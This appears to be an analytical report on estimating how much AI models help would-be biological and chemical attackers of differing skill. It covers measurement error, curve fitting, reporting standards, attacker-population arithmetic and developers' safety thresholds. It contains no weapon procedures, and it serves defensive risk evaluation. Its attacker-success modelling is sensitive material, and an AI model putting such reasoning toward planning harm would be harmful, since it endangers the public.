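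When the uplift curve has a peak, error in measuring skill lowers the peak and raises the sides. Suppose participants in the logistic illustration have an average skill of 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and take a test with a reliability of 0.6. The measured curve then peaks at about 19 points instead of 24.5. People who score 0 gain about 12 points on average, while people whose true skill is 0 gain only 3, because most people who score 0 have a true skill above 0.

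The flattened curve still correctly describes people with a given test score. It misleads only when someone reads it as describing people with a given level of skill. Anyone thinking about attackers has to read it that way, because attackers have not taken the test.

If the relationship is a straight line, dividing the measured slope by the pre-test's reliability corrects the bias. It also widens the confidence interval, so the correction does not strengthen the evidence for an interaction. Detecting the slope with a reliability of 0.6 takes about 1.7 times as many participants as with a perfectly reliable test, so lengthening the pre-test may be a more efficient way to gain power than adding participants.

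The reliability figure must also come from people like those in the trial. If a test's errors have a variance of 4, its reliability is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8, among people whose true skill has a variance of 16. Among novices whose true skill has a variance of only 4, it is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. A trial that recruits only novices therefore has both a narrow range of skill and a less reliable measure of it.

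### Fitting the curves

The simplest method is the regression with an interaction described earlier in this report, which models uplift as a straight line across skill. It suits small trials because it needs only four coefficients, two for each arm, but it cannot show a peak at intermediate skill. In the invented bench task in the previous section, beginners gained 9 points, students 28 and specialists 5. If equal numbers of them scored 0, 10 and 20 on a pre-test, the best-fitting line would fall from 16 points to 12 and would estimate the students' gain at 14 points, half the actual figure.

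A logistic regression with the same four coefficients can produce a peak, but the peak comes mostly from the formula. If using the AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount, the largest gain in percentage points always falls where the success rates with and without the AI are equally far from 50%. The fitted curve will peak there even if the trial recruited nobody at that skill level. Readers therefore need the raw success rates next to the fitted curves to judge whether a peak comes from the data or the formula.

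Splines allow more shapes. A cubic spline consists of short curves that join smoothly at chosen points called knots, and a natural spline also runs straight beyond the outermost knots. With four knots, the two arms need eight coefficients in total instead of four. This can show uplift that rises and then falls, but the result can depend on the number and position of the knots, so researchers should choose them before they see the results. In a small trial, one lucky participant near one end of the skill range can also bend the curve.

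A Bayesian smooth curve starts from a prior distribution for how sharply success can change with skill. The data then shift the curve away from the prior, but only slightly at skill levels with few participants. The model produces a large set of plausible curves, which researchers can use to calculate, for example, the probability that uplift is higher at skill level 4 than at level 8. As with partial pooling, the result of a small trial depends heavily on the prior, so researchers should show how the curve changes under a looser prior.

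With any flexible method, modeling the unaided curve and the uplift curve is safer than smoothing the two arms separately and subtracting. Separate smoothing can make one arm's curve bend more than the other's, which shows up as spurious variation in uplift after subtraction.

Data from a trial of about 150 people can usually support at most a straight line on a stated scale. Splines and Bayesian curves are more useful in trials with many hundreds of participants, or when earlier trials provide a well-founded prior.

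### Bands, and where the data stop

An uplift curve needs a band to show its uncertainty. A pointwise 95% band has a 95% chance of containing the true uplift at any one skill level chosen in advance, while a simultaneous 95% band has a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve. The difference matters because readers look for the most striking feature of a graph, which carries the same risk of false findings as testing many subgroups.

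For a straight line, a pointwise band extends 1.96 standard errors either side and a simultaneous one about 2.45. The 150-person trial from earlier in this report, with success rates near 10%, would have these margins if it had measured skill on a continuous scale:

| Distance from average skill (illustration) | Pointwise margin | Simultaneous margin |
|---|---|---|
| At the average | ±10 points | ±12 points |
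| 1 standard deviation | ±14 points | ±17 points |
| 2 standard deviations | ±21 points | ±27 points |
| 3 standard deviations | ±30 points | ±38 points |

Readers can use the pointwise band for a question fixed beforehand, such as how much the model helps someone with a relevant degree. They need the simultaneous band to find where uplift peaks or whether it exceeds a limit anywhere. They can also use the simultaneous band as a quick check for variation. If a horizontal line fits inside it along its full length, the data are compatible with the same uplift at every skill level.

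Researchers should draw the confidence band around the uplift curve itself. If a plot shows only a separate band for each arm, readers tend to check whether the two bands overlap, but they can overlap even when the uplift is statistically significant.

Both kinds of band assume that the fitted shape is right, so they are far too narrow outside the range of the data. Suppose a trial of the model in the logistic illustration recruits only people with skill between 0 and 2, where uplift rises from 3 points to 15. A straight line through those values predicts an uplift of 51 points at a skill of 8, where unaided people succeed 98% of the time and the true uplift is 1 point.

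The graph should mark each participant's skill with a tick along the skill axis, using a separate row for each arm, and the curve should end where the ticks become sparse. For the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, most of the ticks would be in the left-hand third of the axis, so the curve should end there.

### A minimum report

A reader needs the following to judge how uplift varies with skill:

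- how and when the researchers measured skill, and how reliable the measure is among people like the participants
- the number of people and successes in each arm at several levels of skill
- the average uplift, and the uplift curve or its slope, with the type of band and the scale
- the fitting method, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- the range of skill that the participants cover
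- the model version, its safeguards, the control arm's tools and the time allowed
- the amount of uplift, and the level of skill, that would have changed the decision about the model

The counts matter most, because other researchers can use them to fit their own curves and combine trials. The vertical axis also needs an exact label, such as "completed the trial's three tasks". NTI (2026) stresses that no biological evaluation directly measures biological risk, in its outline of a working group on interpreting such evaluations.

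Current standards ask for only part of this. STREAM's 28 criteria cover benchmark tests of a model alone, and its advice on uplift studies is a provisional appendix based on interviews with people who have run them. The appendix acknowledges that uplift could depend on many characteristics of the user and that researchers do not yet understand how. But it asks evaluators to describe their participants, not to break down the results by skill. The table compares its advice with what Anthropic disclosed about a trial of Mythos Preview, in which biologists wrote a plan for a difficult virology procedure:

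| Item | STREAM's advice on uplift studies | Mythos Preview trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' background | Yes, including how evaluators defined "novice" | Biologists at PhD level without weapons expertise |
| Sample size | Yes, including what the study has the power to show | 6 people with the internet only, 10 with an older model, 12 with the new one |
| Model and safeguards | Yes | A version without safeguards |
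| Results by skill | No | No, only by arm |

The trial estimates uplift for users at roughly one skill level. Plans by people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. The trial does not measure uplift for people with an undergraduate degree, who are the users named in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

Other system cards describe users of different skill without measuring uplift for each. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged uplift to be limited for attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and uncertain for those with expertise. OpenAI's threshold for treating GPT-5 as high-risk in biology is meaningfully helping a novice. The company applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

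The September card for Mythos 5.1 comes closest to comparing skill levels. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone experienced in using AI models, devised a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had relevant specialists and three had generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably distinguish their work from that of the generalist teams, and Anthropic agreed with its partner's view that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

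However, all five teams had the model, so the exercise gives two points on the curve with the model and none on the curve without it. Generalists may have gained far more than specialists, or the task may not have needed a specialist. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed it without the model, but they were guessing. In another exercise in the same card, plans by Anthropic's science fellows were marginally feasible, while experts' plans were largely feasible. That suggests skill still mattered, but this exercise had no control arm either.

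Opinions about how people would perform without AI are a poor substitute for a control arm, partly because people may misjudge how much it helps them. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, which would mean the uplift curve slopes downwards as skill increases. But one of them warned that people may simply not notice its mistakes outside their own field.

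Developers may find even a short list demanding. Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM's criteria for benchmark tests, leaving out uplift trials. All three missed the same seven criteria, including the requirement to state what evidence would show the report's conclusions to be wrong. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added these scores, the model beat human experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

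Secrecy is a weak reason to leave out the skill data, because the number of successes at each test score does not show anyone how to carry out an attack. If a detail is sensitive, STREAM suggests giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that body's confirmation.

### Small samples and false precision

A smooth curve can look like a finding even when its shape is mostly assumed, and readers tend to remember the line and forget the uncertainty band. This is a serious objection to reporting uplift as a curve, and it rules out doing so for a trial with only 12 people in one arm and six in the other.

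Replacing the curve with two bars still requires an assumption about how uplift varies with skill, namely that it is constant within each group and jumps at the cut-off. The bars look more cautious only because they show less detail, and they are no more precise. If the 150-person trial divided its participants into two equal groups, each group's uplift would have a standard error of 6.9 points, the same as the straight line has one standard deviation from the average.

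Publishing only the average uplift avoids any claim about skill, but readers will apply that average to everyone. Reporting a single slope with its confidence interval is better, because an estimate such as "1 point less uplift per mark, with an interval from 4 less to 2 more" makes the uncertainty hard to miss. However, a single slope can't show uplift that peaks among users of intermediate skill.

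The best way to plot the results depends on the size of the trial. With a few dozen people, researchers should plot a dot for each participant, with skill on one axis and result on the other, and draw no line. Anthropic could have done this for its biologists, using years of experience as the measure of skill. With 150 people, researchers can add a straight line with its uncertainty band and a table of successes at three or four levels of skill. With 1,500, a flexible curve is worth fitting, because the pointwise margins in the band table shrink by about two thirds, to ±3 points at average skill and ±7 points two standard deviations away.

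Researchers who publish a curve from a small trial can show its uncertainty by drawing 20 or 30 plausible curves instead of a single line. If some rise, some fall and some peak in the middle, readers can see that the trial has not established which users gain most.

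## From a skill curve to a population of possible attackers

The number of successful attacks a model would add depends on the uplift curve and on how many people at each level of skill try. If N(s) is the number of attempts by people with skill s, and τ(s) is their uplift as a difference in success rates, then

added successes = Σ N(s) × τ(s)

where the sum runs over all skill levels. A trial's average weights τ(s) by who volunteered, but a risk judgement needs weights from the people who might attempt harm.

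| Group (illustration) | Attempts | Without the model | With the model | Uplift | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.04 points | 4 |
| Trained people | 100 | 5% | 8% | 3 points | 3 |

The model raises the number of successful attacks from 6 to 13. A trial with equal numbers of novices and trained people would find an average uplift of 1.52 percentage points. Anyone who applied that average to all 10,100 attempts would predict about 154 added successes instead of 7.

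Uplift per attempt is 75 times as large among trained people, but novices make 100 times as many attempts, so they add slightly more successes. Changing any one assumption by a modest amount reverses the order:

| Change to one assumption (illustration) | Added by novices | Added by trained people |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 3 |
| Novices succeed 0.03% of the time with the model | 2 | 3 |
| Only 7,000 novices try | 2.8 | 3 |
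| 150 trained people try | 4 | 4.5 |
| Trained people succeed 10% of the time with the model | 4 | 5 |

The novices' success rates are also far too low for a trial to measure. Distinguishing 0.05% from 0.01% with 80% power would take roughly 60,000 novices, while distinguishing 8% from 5% would take about 2,100 trained people. A trial that gave the model to 77 novices would probably record no successes. That result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.8%, or 380 successes in 10,000 attempts.

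### Severity of harm

Successful attacks differ in how much damage they do, so estimating the added harm also requires multiplying each group's added successes by h(s), the average harm from a successful attack by someone with skill s. In the illustration, trained people add more harm than novices if their successful attacks are, on average, more than a third more harmful.

A model can also make an attack more harmful without making it more likely to succeed. If p₀ and h₀ are the success rate and the harm per success without the model, and p₁ and h₁ are the same quantities with it, then

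added harm = Σ N(s) × [p₁(s)h₁(s) − p₀(s)h₀(s)]

Suppose every successful attack does 10 units of harm. Novices then add 40 units and trained people add 30. If the model also raises the harm from a trained person's success to 12 units, trained people add 46. Ten of the extra 16 units come from the five attacks that would have succeeded anyway. A trial that counts only successes would not detect those ten units.

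In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats attackers of different skill as separate threats. One threat is individuals or small groups with limited resources who obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. The other is expert-backed teams that develop a new one. Anthropic considers the second threat much less likely but potentially far more damaging. It gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because the expected harm could be substantial even if few people try.

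According to the same report, Anthropic thinks chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. The formula leaves this out by treating each success as independent of the others, though a first attack may well make a second one harder.

### Is novice uplift the wrong quantity?

Critics of novice trials argue that expert uplift matters more and appears earlier. They reason that experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they should benefit from a new capability before novices do. By the time a beginner can finish a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help, people with partial training may have spent years using similar models to get past their own obstacles.

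This premise is plausible for new problems and bench work, but less so for known tasks at a computer, where novices seem to gain more. An agent that can complete such a task alone may become useful to both groups at the same time.

The critics also assume that developers will wait for novices to succeed. A company whose threshold refers to novices could keep releasing stronger models until a trial showed a novice completing the task, long after the models had become dangerous when used by experts. So far, developers have sometimes acted earlier. In the Claude Opus 4 trial mentioned earlier, the uplift ratio was about 2.5, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. This reply to the critics holds only if developers keep acting on such uncertain evidence.

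Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out chemical attacks and attempted biological ones, had members with graduate degrees in science. A senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But these cases show who could mount an attack without AI. Novices who gave up early or never started rarely appear in the historical record, and a model might change their prospects most.

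The main reply to the critics is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million is willing to attempt mass murder, in a country of 300 million people that has 200,000 biologists with PhDs. About 300 people in the general population would then be willing, compared with an expected 0.2 among the biologists, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. Even if uplift per attempt is 75 times as large for the biologists, it would add 20 times as many successful attacks in the general population.

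However, not everyone willing to kill would try to make a pathogen. If only one in 100 of the willing novices chose biology over a gun or a bomb, and every willing biologist chose it, the ratio of novices to biologists would fall to 15 to 1, and the biologists would add five times as many successes as the novices. Population counts also leave out recruitment. A group that wants a biologist will look for one, so trained people can make up a much larger share of attackers than of the population.

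Another reply is that experts are hard to recruit and compare, since "expert" can mean a recent postdoc or a professor with decades of experience. This helps explain why so many trials recruit novices, but it isn't evidence that expert uplift is small. A crossover trial, in which each expert works both with and without AI, would remove much of the difficulty in comparing experts, provided that the first condition had little effect on performance in the second.

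The critics are right that a low uplift result for novices cannot show that a model is safe. But they have not shown that experts add more to the total risk, because that depends on how many attacks each group attempts, which neither side knows. A developer that measures uplift in only one group is in effect assuming that the other group adds little.

Choosing between novices and experts also leaves out people with intermediate skill. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 novices in the first illustration have a relevant undergraduate degree, that their success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that the other 9,000 never succeed. The novices' average success rate still rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, but all four added successes come from the graduates.

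### What trials cannot supply

Even a perfect trial would measure only τ(s). It could not estimate N(s), because its participants are volunteers standing in for attackers. Anthropic lists uncertainty about "threat actor characteristics and skill levels" among the reasons it cannot tell how much its models would help a real attacker. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and cannot definitively predict misuse. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses how to convert capability evaluations into risk assessments.

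#### Who the attackers are

Developers do observe some attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals. In the cyber cases, an activist using stolen access keys, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

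Some users of concern in biology also have scientific training. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". This does not establish that they intended to build a weapon.

These cases show that attackers vary widely in skill, but they can't be used to set the formula's weights. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and it sees only the attackers it catches using its own models. The most skilled attackers may be the best at avoiding detection. Anthropic also warns that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. As models improve, investigators will therefore find it harder to infer an attacker's skill from the attack.

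#### Persistence and resources

A trial lasts hours or weeks, but an attacker may keep trying for years. Suppose a trained person's chance of success on each attempt rises from 5% to 8% with the model, and the attempts are independent. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 64% to 81%, so uplift is 17 percentage points instead of 3. Over 60 attempts, it rises from 95% to 99%, and uplift falls back to 4 points because nearly everyone would have succeeded without the model.

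Persistence can also change which group adds more successes. The table counts attackers who succeed at least once, using the success rates and numbers of people from the first illustration:

| Tries per person (illustration) | Successful novices added | Successful trained people added |
|---|---|---|
| One try each | 4 | 3 |
| 20 tries each | 80 | 17 |
| Novices give up after one try, trained people make 20 | 4 | 17 |

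A persistent attacker can also switch methods. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes a study left out. The same interviewee thought researchers often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. For a release decision, τ(s) should cover the whole period in which attackers could use the model.

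Money and materials also matter. Only for radiological attacks did Gupta and colleagues confirm a meaningful uplift in planning. Anthropic leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its February analysis because it thinks access to materials limits those attackers more than knowledge does. A much better plan may lead to few additional successful attacks if hardly anyone can get the materials it requires.

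### How a model changes who attempts at all

So far, N(s) has been the same with and without the model. But people who would never have tried may decide to try once a model makes success seem possible. If N₀ is the number of attempts without the model and N₁ the number with it, then at each skill level

added successes = N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

The first term is the uplift among people who would have tried anyway, and the second is the number of successes from new attempts. If the model increases attempts by half in both groups of the first illustration, novices have 6.5 more successes, 2.5 of them from new attempts, and trained people have 7 more, 4 of them from new attempts. The same proportional rise in attempts adds more successes among trained people because more of their attempts succeed.

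A trial cannot estimate the second term because the organisers ask everyone to attempt the task. A model that did not improve anyone's chance of success would show no uplift in a trial, but it could still lead to more attacks if it gave people false confidence.

*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* argues that capability is better understood as the time and money an attack would take than as something a person either has or lacks. Fewer people will try something that takes two years of reading than something that takes two weeks, so a language model could lead to more attempts even if sceptics are right that a terrorist could eventually find anything it provides in the scientific literature. The essay suggests that the low cost of biological weapons was perhaps one reason the United States ended its own programme, which had given poorer countries an excuse to start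 theirs.

Extra attempts do not always mean extra harm. Anthropic points out that the damage attributable to AI depends partly on what the attacker would have done otherwise. If a model leads someone to spend a year failing to make a pathogen when they would otherwise have used a gun, they have done less harm because of the model.

Developers can influence who attempts an attack by restricting access to their models. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Google is expanding access to its models and agents for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, and it classes these restricted releases as low-risk. Vetting should remove nearly all malicious users, but those who remain are likely to be trained. Expert uplift therefore matters more for a restricted release, even if novices would account for most of the total uplift from a public one.

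### The users named in safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Most thresholds for biological and chemical weapons specify a type of user, so they refer to a particular part of the uplift curve.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two such thresholds. The threshold for known weapons is whether a model can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". The threshold for new weapons, discussed in the previous section, is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need. The policy gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and suggests that there may be a few hundred such specialists. This version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic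 still listed it as current on December 2.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI releases any model that reaches a "High" threshold. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help "novice" actors create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

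Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines users by their resources instead of their skill. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

| Threshold | User | Compared with | Part of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background | Not specified | Vertical gap at low to middle skill |
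| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | Horizontal gap from PhD to world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Vertical gap at low to middle skill |
| Google, weapons | Low to medium resources | Tools without generative AI | No fixed level of skill |
| OpenAI, cyber | None named | Existing limits on scaling attacks | The whole curve and the number of attempts |
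| Google, cyber | None named | Tools without generative AI | The whole curve |

The "novice" in these thresholds is therefore someone with some technical education. A trial restricted to people with no scientific training would provide little evidence of whether a model had crossed either company's threshold, because many of them fall below that level. A trial of PhD biologists would also leave out these users. The most suitable participants would be people with a relevant degree but little practical experience, like the 1,000 graduates in the earlier illustration.

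Anthropic has changed its threshold for new weapons more than once, altering both which part of the skill curve matters and how severe the harm must be. In March 2025, it added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes. By February 2026, the threshold was whether a model could significantly help actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised it again in May to fit the threat better. The July version requires the model to replace specialists, a higher bar than significant help, but the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

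Google's wording comes closest to the formula because expected harm combines the chance of an attack with its severity. Google adds that its safeguards assessment may consider how often people attempt misuse, which brings in N(s). But resources are a poor guide to skill. A doctoral student with no money and a wealthy person with no training could both count as having low to medium resources in some sense, and a model might help them very differently. Google's framework also says low to medium resourced actors would probably experience the most uplift in this area, which is a claim about the shape of the curve, and few trials have tested anything like it.

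The cyber thresholds don't specify a type of user. OpenAI's covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks from start to finish. A model could meet that description by letting one skilled attacker make 1,000 attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. An uplift trial that gives each person a single target would not detect this change.

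The companies have reached different conclusions about their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic said its most capable models might meet its threshold for known weapons but not its threshold for new ones. The investment platform Webull later reported that Anthropic was treating its models as having crossed the first threshold but not the second. In July, a Google DeepMind vice president told Axios that Google DeepMind's models had not reached the company's critical level. The companies are asking about different users and comparing them with different baselines, so these statements do not show that Google's models are less dangerous.
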